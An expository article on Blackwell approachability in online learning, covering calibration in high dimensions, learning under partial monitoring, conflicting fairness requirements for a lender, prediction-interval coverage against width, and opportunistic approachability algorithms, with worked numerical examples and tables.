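For d possible outcomes, or for rain in d cities at once, the algorithm reaches average error ε within d^(O(1/ε)) days. Previous bounds for d cities were exponential in d. Fishelson and Mohri also prove that no other choice of weights improves the bound by more than a constant factor. But for forecasts in a Euclidean ball, where the bound does not depend on the dimension, the explicit constants in the proof guarantee an average error below 0.1 only after about 10^123 days.

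### From forecasts to approachability in high dimensions

A learner can solve any approachability problem that satisfies the response condition by making calibrated forecasts of the opponent's next action and playing a good reply to each forecast. Perchet (2018), in *Calibration and Internal no-Regret with Partial Monitoring*, builds approachability strategies this way, and since calibration itself follows from approachability, he calls the two equivalent in some sense. The equivalence does not preserve rates, because a rain forecaster's total calibration error grows faster than √T, while a learner who plays a fixed game directly can keep the loss to order √T.

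The comparison can change when there are very many coordinates. Fishelson and Mohri adapt their algorithm so that the learner stores its reply to each average and plays the mixture of stored replies with the same weights. They measure distances so that no payoff is longer than 1. The average payoff's distance to the target is then at most a constant times ψ/ln T, where ψ depends on the shapes of the two players' action sets.

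If either action set is a Euclidean ball, or both are cubes, ψ is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on the dimension, so neither does the learner's bound of exp(O(1/ε)) rounds to reach accuracy ε. Analysing the cube game through calibration alone would leave an extra factor of ln d.

In a fixed game, a bound of 1/ln T is far worse than Blackwell's 1/√T. It helps only when the dimension is large enough relative to T. For example, a bound of the form √(D/T) for a game with D coordinates equals 1/ln T after a million rounds if D ≈ 5,200, ignoring constants. For larger D, the logarithmic bound is smaller.

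### When the learner sees only signals

The loss can also grow faster than √T in a game that never changes, if the learner does not see the opponent's moves. Suppose the learner in the earlier example with two experts, whose losses are 0 or 1, has three moves. It can follow expert 1 or expert 2 and learn nothing about the losses, or it can ask, which gives it a loss of 1 but reveals both experts' losses for that round.

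Kwon and Perchet (2017) study such games in general in *Online Learning and Blackwell Approachability with Partial Monitoring*. The learner receives a random signal whose distribution may depend on both players' moves. The *flag* of an opponent action q is the list of signal distributions that q would produce, one for each learner move. The learner can never tell apart two actions with the same flag. A closed convex target is reachable exactly when, for every flag, the learner has a mixed action that puts the payoff in the target for every opponent action with that flag. In the example, the signal from asking determines each expert's average loss. A learner who knew the flag could follow the better expert, so zero regret is reachable.

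Learning the flag adds more than √T to the loss. Suppose expert 1 loses with probability 0.5, and the opponent secretly flips a coin to decide whether expert 2 loses with probability 0.49 or 0.51. For a learner who asks m times at the start and then follows the expert who looks better, the expected added loss over a million rounds is roughly as follows.

| Times asked m | Cost of asking | Chance of following the wrong expert | Cost of wrong choices | Total |
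|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 26% | 2,630 | 3,130 |
| 2,500 | 1,250 | 16% | 1,580 | 2,830 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 230 | 5,230 |

If the learner saw the losses for free, Cover's algorithm would keep the regret to about 400.

The learner needs about 1/δ² questions to detect a difference of δ between the experts. The opponent chooses δ = T^(−1/3), so finding the better expert takes about T^(2/3) questions, each of which adds about 1/2 to the loss. A learner who asks far fewer has to guess, and a wrong guess adds δT = T^(2/3). A general lower bound from 2006 has the same order.

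Kwon and Perchet's algorithm matches this rate for every reachable target with flat sides. The learner picks a move uniformly at random in a share γ of the rounds. When a move with probability 1/100 comes up, the learner counts its signal 100 times, which makes the estimate of the flag correct on average but noisy. The random moves add order γT to the loss and the noise adds order √(T/γ). These balance at γ = T^(−1/3), where each is of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the learner explores 1 per cent of the time, up to constants. The best earlier bound that did not worsen with the dimension was T^(4/5). For regret, *Internal Regret with Partial Monitoring. Calibration-Based Optimal Algorithms* (2011) had already reached T^(2/3).

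If the signal does not depend on the learner's own move, the learner does not need to explore, and Kwon and Perchet recover the √T rate. One example is a learner who receives a noisy report on both experts in every round, whichever move it makes.

Bartók and co-workers proved that the lowest total regret under such signals can grow like √T, T^(2/3) or T, depending on the signals. In the two-expert example, removing the option to ask changes the rate from T^(2/3) to T, because the learner is then blind and, by Katz's theorem, cannot reach the target.

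## Fairness requirements that conflict: using the theorem to find what is possible

Unlike a calibrated forecaster, who has one requirement to meet, someone who makes decisions about people often has several, and it may not be obvious whether any strategy can meet them all. In *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021) use the response condition to determine whether such a strategy exists for decisions about people from different groups.

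Suppose a lender receives one loan application a day. Half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. In group A, 80 per cent live in the North and 20 per cent in the South, and in group B it is the other way round. The lender sees the applicant's district before deciding, but learns the group only afterwards. The opponent, who decides whether the applicant repays, also sees the district and, in some versions, the group.

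### Writing the requirements as payoffs

Each requirement becomes a few coordinates of the payoff vector. For the forecasts, the lender uses N evenly spaced probabilities of repayment.

| Requirement | Payoff in one round | Target for the average |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | payoff received minus the payoff of each fixed decision | no negative coordinate |
| No regret within groups | the same, with a separate copy for each group | no negative coordinate |
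| Calibration | forecast minus outcome, in the coordinate of the forecast used | absolute values add up to at most 1/N |
| Calibration within groups | the same, with a copy for each group, divided by the group's share | absolute values add up to at most 1/N |
| Equal average forecasts (demographic parity) | the forecast, in the group's coordinate, divided by the group's share | coordinates differ by at most 1/N |
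| Equal average payoffs | the payoff received, in the group's coordinate, divided by the group's share | coordinates differ by at most a tolerance ε |

On a day when the applicant is from group A, group B's coordinates are all 0. Dividing by the group's share turns an average over all days into an average per member of the group. To impose two requirements together, the lender joins their coordinates into one longer vector, and each part has to end up in its own target.

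The lender's action is now a table with one mixed decision for each district. The opponent's action is a table of repayment probabilities, with one for each district, or one for each pair of district and group if the opponent sees the group. The expected payoff averages over applicants and is still linear in each table. So the response condition is that for every table the opponent can choose, the lender has a table that puts the expected payoff in the target.

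### A case where the response condition fails

Suppose the lender predicts "repays" or "defaults" and earns 1 for each correct prediction. It wants no regret within either group. The opponent sees the groups and makes everyone in A repay and everyone in B default.

Let n and s be the probabilities of predicting "repays" in the North and in the South. The lender's error rates are

group A: 0.8(1 − n) + 0.2(1 − s), group B: 0.2n + 0.8s.

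The two groups' error rates add up to 1 − 0.6n + 0.6s, which is at least 0.4. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 0.2 or more, even though a fixed prediction for that group would never be wrong. The response condition fails, so the loss grows like T.

The lender's best table assigns "repays" to the North and "defaults" to the South. It is correct on about 8,000 of 10,000 applications, 3,000 more than making the same prediction for everyone, so the lender's overall regret is far below zero. But it wrongly predicts default for the 1,000 members of group A who live in the South, and repayment for the 1,000 members of group B who live in the North.

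The 0.6 in the formula is the *total variation distance* between the two groups' distributions over districts. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of districts. If it were 1, the lender could tell the group from the district and predict perfectly. If it were 0, the lender could do no better than an error rate of 0.5 in each group.

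The response condition can fail even if the opponent has no influence. Suppose the lender must send each applicant a letter in one of two languages, and each group reads only one of them. By the same calculation, in one of the groups at least 20 per cent of the letters are in a language the recipients cannot read.

### Which combinations are possible

Chzhen and colleagues work through several combinations this way. The lender never sees the group in advance, and the answers leave out the grid's small rounding errors.

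| Requirements | Can the lender guarantee them? |
|---|---|
| Overall calibration and equal average forecasts | always |
| No regret within groups | if the district reveals the group, or if neither the payoffs nor the opponent's choices depend on the group |
| Overall no regret and equal average payoffs | not in general |
| Calibration within groups | if the district reveals the group, or if the opponent does not see it |
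| Calibration within groups and equal average forecasts | only if the opponent does not see the group and the district carries no information about it |

For the first row, a lender who knew the opponent's table could forecast the overall repayment rate for every applicant. These forecasts are equal and right on average. Against the opponent above, however, every applicant gets a forecast of 50 per cent, although everyone in A repays and nobody in B does. The forecasts therefore don't help the lender tell who will repay.

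The third row fails for a different reason. Suppose everyone in the North defaults and 55 per cent of applicants in the South do. "Defaults" is then the best prediction in both districts, so a lender without regret has to make it almost always. It is right for 91 per cent of group A and 64 per cent of group B. To close this 27-point gap, the lender would have to make worse predictions on purpose, which would create regret. Seeing the group would not help, because "defaults" is the best prediction for every applicant. Chzhen and colleagues find a positive result only for a lender who sees the group, and only by assuming that each fixed decision gives both groups nearly the same average payoff whatever the opponent does. They call this assumption heavy and of limited interest.

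### The price of equal forecasts

When two requirements conflict, the lender can relax both and ask which pairs of tolerances it can guarantee. Let ε be the sum of the two groups' calibration errors, and δ the difference between their average forecasts.

Take first an opponent who sees the groups, and let all of A repay and none of B. No forecast for A is ever too high, so A's calibration error is 1 minus its average forecast. No forecast for B is ever too low, so B's error is its average forecast. Together

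ε = 1 − (average forecast for A − average forecast for B) ≥ 1 − δ.

Since the forecasts depend only on the district, the two averages can differ by at most 0.6. So ε is at least 0.4 even if the lender does not care about equality.

If the opponent sees only the district, it can make everyone in the North repay and nobody in the South, so 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B repay. Each group's calibration error is at least the difference between its average forecast and its repayment rate. The repayment rates differ by 0.6 and the average forecasts by at most δ, so ε ≥ 0.6 − δ.

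Chzhen and colleagues prove that the lender can match both lower bounds to within 1/N. If the opponent sees the groups, the lender forecasts 50 per cent with probability 1 − τ. With probability τ, it takes the group that is more common in the applicant's district and forecasts that group's repayment rate there. If the opponent sees only the district, the lender mixes the district's repayment rate with one forecast common to all applicants. The compromise is set by τ, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

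| Difference in average forecasts δ | Calibration error ε, opponent sees the group | Calibration error ε, opponent sees only the district |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In each column the two errors add up to a constant, as the shortfalls of the repairer's two customers do. The theorem doesn't determine which row the lender should choose, but it rules out any option better than those in the table.

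### When the lender does not know the proportions

These replies use the shares of each group in each district, which a lender would have to estimate as applications arrive. Chzhen and colleagues show that Blackwell's strategy still works with estimates, but the bound on the distance gains a term proportional to the average estimation error so far. If there are finitely many districts, this error shrinks like 1/√t, and the total loss stays of order √T. If the lender sees a continuous quantity such as income, the error may shrink only like t^(−1/5), and the bound on the total loss grows like T^(4/5).

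The compromise in the table also depends on the total variation distance, so the lender does not know its target at the start. It can choose τ, estimate the target at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and aim for the latest estimate between those rounds. The lender makes each estimate slightly too large so that it very probably contains the true target.

The general strategy becomes slow when there are many groups, because the computation per round grows at least in proportion to their number. For calibration within groups, Gupta and co-workers give a specialised method that needs a number of rounds growing only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

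### Prediction intervals: coverage against width

The same test shows what coverage and average width a forecaster can guarantee for prediction intervals. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* uses these two criteria.

Suppose a temperature forecaster has made nine past errors, of 1, 2, …, 9 degrees, and knows that no error can reach 20. It can announce an empty interval, its prediction plus or minus one of the past errors, or its prediction plus or minus 20. The possible widths are 0, 2, 4, …, 18 and 40 degrees.

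With the baker's rule, a forecaster who wants 75 per cent coverage issues the widest interval on 75 per cent of days and the empty one on the rest, so the average width is 30. No strategy can guarantee a smaller average, because if every error is larger than 9 degrees, only the widest interval covers the outcome, and a forecaster with 75 per cent coverage must have used it on 75 per cent of days. In general, if W is the greatest width, a forecaster can guarantee both coverage c and average width w exactly when w ≥ cW.

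No one can therefore guarantee 75 per cent coverage with an average width of 20 against every sequence of outcomes. If widths are measured as fractions of W, the best compromise against errors that are always larger than 9 degrees is 62.5 per cent coverage with an average width of 25, which misses each goal by 0.125.

The nine old errors divide the range up to the limit of 20 into ten gaps. If new errors behave like the old ones, a new error is equally likely to fall into any of these gaps, and the forecaster can do much better.

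| Coverage wanted | Width if new errors behave like old ones | Smallest width it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 12 | 22 |
| 75% | 16 | 30 |
| 85% | 18 | 34 |

The middle column uses a single interval every day, which covers slightly more than the forecaster asked for. A forecaster would like to get the results in the middle column when the data allow it, and still keep the coverage when they do not.

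### Hindsight asks for too much

The example from Mannor and colleagues in an earlier section shows that a learner cannot always match the best fixed action in hindsight, which would be one way to do better than the worst case whenever the opponent allows it. In that example, Top gives losses (3, 4) against Left and (4, 3) against Right, while Bottom gives (0, 5) and (5, 0). The overall loss is the larger of the two average losses.

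Let m be the fraction of rounds in which the opponent plays its more frequent move, Left or Right. In hindsight, always playing Top would have given an average loss of 3 + m, and always playing Bottom 5m. The smaller loss is 2.5 when the opponent plays both moves equally often and 4 when it plays only one. But a learner that guarantees an average loss of at most 4 cannot get below 3.5 if the opponent switches from Left to Right halfway.

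A common remedy is to replace the hindsight value with the smallest concave function of the opponent's average action that is never below it. The learner can always reach this weaker goal. But in the example, the hindsight value is 4 at both ends, so the concave function is 4 everywhere, and a learner who always plays Top does better than that.

Mannor and colleagues propose a goal between the two. The learner chooses in advance a reply to every opponent action. Given the opponent's average action, it considers every way of splitting the game into parts with that overall average, and supposes it had made the chosen reply in each part. The goal is the worst result over all the splits. In the example, the best reply is Bottom when m is at most 3/4 and Top otherwise. If λ is the share of Left in some part, the reply's loss is at most 4 − λ in the first coordinate and 3 + λ in the second. The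 worst split therefore gives 3 + m, which equals the lower bound of 3.5 above when the opponent plays Left half the time.

Their learner doesn't need to know the payoff function, and it also works if it sees only the payoff vector of the move it made. In that case, it occasionally picks a move at random to estimate the payoff vectors of the other moves, as Kwon and Perchet's learner did in the last section. The extra error vanishes as the game gets longer.

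### Aiming at one's own replies

Bernstein and Shimkin's response-based learner also starts from a reply p\*(q) to each opponent action q. Its target is the convex hull of the payoffs g(p\*(q), q), meaning all weighted averages of those payoffs. This target is always reachable because the response condition holds by construction.

A learner whose original target S is out of reach can pick, for each q, the reply whose payoff is closest to S. Its average payoff then ends up no further from S than the payoff of the worst of these replies.

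It also suits targets that are hard to describe except through replies. *Linear swap regret* compares the learner with every rule that turns its actions into other legal actions by a linear formula plus a constant. Checking all such rules is intractable in general, but the best reply to a known loss vector is easy to find. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* uses this to keep this regret to order d√T for actions with d coordinates, after a one-off rescaling of the action set that may be slow. The previous efficient algorithm had a bound of order d⁴√T or worse. No learner can improve on d√T by more than a constant factor for large T.

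### Opportunistic approachability

The convex hull of the payoffs from all the replies includes payoffs from replies to actions the opponent may never use. For a convex set Q of opponent actions, let S(Q) be the convex hull of the payoffs from replying to actions in Q. Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin called a learner *opportunistic* if its average payoff approaches S(Q) whenever the opponent stays in Q, even though the learner does not know Q.

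In the game with Top and Bottom, suppose the opponent's share of Left stays between 0.4 and 0.6 in every round. The reply is then always Bottom, and S(Q) is the segment from (2, 3) to (3, 2). An opportunistic learner loses at most about 3 per round, while one who always plays Top can lose up to 3.6. Against the opponent who plays Left first and Right later, Q has to contain every mixture, so the learner gains nothing from being opportunistic.

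An unreachable target can become reachable this way. If the learner can answer every action in Q with a reply that puts the payoff in the convex target S, then S(Q) lies inside S. For example, the lender may want calibration within groups against an opponent who sees the groups. If the opponent happens to give both groups in a district the same repayment rate, announcing that rate is a good reply. The tables of repayment rates with this property form a convex set, so an opportunistic lender who sees the opponent's table after each round can reach a target that it could not guarantee against every opponent.

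The original algorithm of 2014 replies to calibrated forecasts, as Perchet's strategies in the last section do. The strategy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* also works this way. Every day it forecasts how likely the next error is to fall in each gap between past errors, and issues the narrowest interval that would have enough coverage if the forecast were right. It achieves the required coverage whatever the outcomes. A forecaster who wants 75 per cent coverage gets an average width of 16 if new errors behave like the old ones, and at most 18 if their distribution drifts slightly. The usual gradient method also keeps its coverage, but in the favourable case its intervals are wider than necessary, by an amount that grows with the step size.

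For arbitrary outcomes, the strategy itself guarantees only a width of at most 40, the maximum, because it replies with a single interval. If it could mix intervals, it could always mix the empty interval with the widest one, and the guarantee would be 30.

### How much it costs not to know Q

Calibrated forecasts become very slow to learn when the opponent has many moves, as the last section showed, so the opportunistic learner that relies on them is slow too. In February 2026, *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* introduced algorithms that avoid calibration. They assume that the learner sees the opponent's action after each round.

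The simplest algorithm divides the game into about √T blocks of √T rounds.

1. At the start of a block, an outer algorithm picks a direction v in the space of payoffs.
2. During the block, the learner runs a no-regret algorithm that tries to keep the score v·g(p, q) low.
3. After the block, the learner works out the opponent's average action in that block and its own reply to it. The average lies in Q because Q is convex, so the reply's payoff lies in S(Q).
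4. The outer algorithm receives the difference between the block's average payoff and the reply's payoff, and uses it to pick the next direction.

The learner thus finds a point of S(Q) in every block without ever knowing Q. A no-regret algorithm that runs for √T rounds has average regret of order T^(−1/4). This applies both to the learner inside a block and to the outer algorithm, which makes one choice per block, so the distance to S(Q) is also of order T^(−1/4).

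A second algorithm scores each learner action against the worst opponent action seen so far in the block. This score is bounded and can only rise during a block, so its changes add up to a constant at most. Certain no-regret algorithms then have regret that grows logarithmically with the length of the block. Blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds are long enough for the distance to fall to order T^(−1/3). But the learner has to search a fine grid of its own actions, which can take time exponential in their dimension.

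If the opponent's actions form a set of dimension at most 2, as when the opponent has three moves, the learner can use the convex hull of the actions seen so far as Q. An action outside the hull causes an error proportional to its distance from the hull. In the plane, these distances add up to at most order √T, the usual rate.

| Algorithm | Average distance to S(Q) | Total loss | Distance for T = 1,000,000, constants left out |
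|---|---|---|---|
| Simple blocks, fast to compute | T^(−1/4) | T^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Worst action so far, slow to compute | T^(−1/3) | T^(2/3) | 0.010 |
| Opponent's dimension at most 2, fast to compute | T^(−1/2) | √T | 0.001 |

A learner who knew Q from the start would have an ordinary reachable target and a loss of order √T. When the opponent's set has more than three dimensions, it is an open question whether a learner who doesn't know Q must have a larger loss. The hull argument gives a total error of order T^(1 − 1/d) in d dimensions, which grows with d. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* poses the open problem of finding either an efficient algorithm with the √T rate or a proof that T^(2/3) is unavoidable.

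The bound must depend on the dimension d. Suppose the payoff is the inner product of the two players' actions, the learner picks d numbers between −1 and 1, and in round t the opponent picks 1 or −1 at random for coordinate t and 0 for the others. A learner who knew the sign could always earn 1, so S(Q) is the single number 1. But earlier rounds don't help the learner predict the next sign, so its expected payoff over the first d rounds is 0.

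The algorithms also work when the opponent leaves Q in a small share of rounds, but the bound on the distance is larger. If the opponent leaves Q in one round out of a thousand and the learner's actions have dimension 2, the bound grows by a term of order 0.13. It is not known whether this problem is harder than the one in which the opponent always stays in Q, or whether a fast algorithm for it exists in general.
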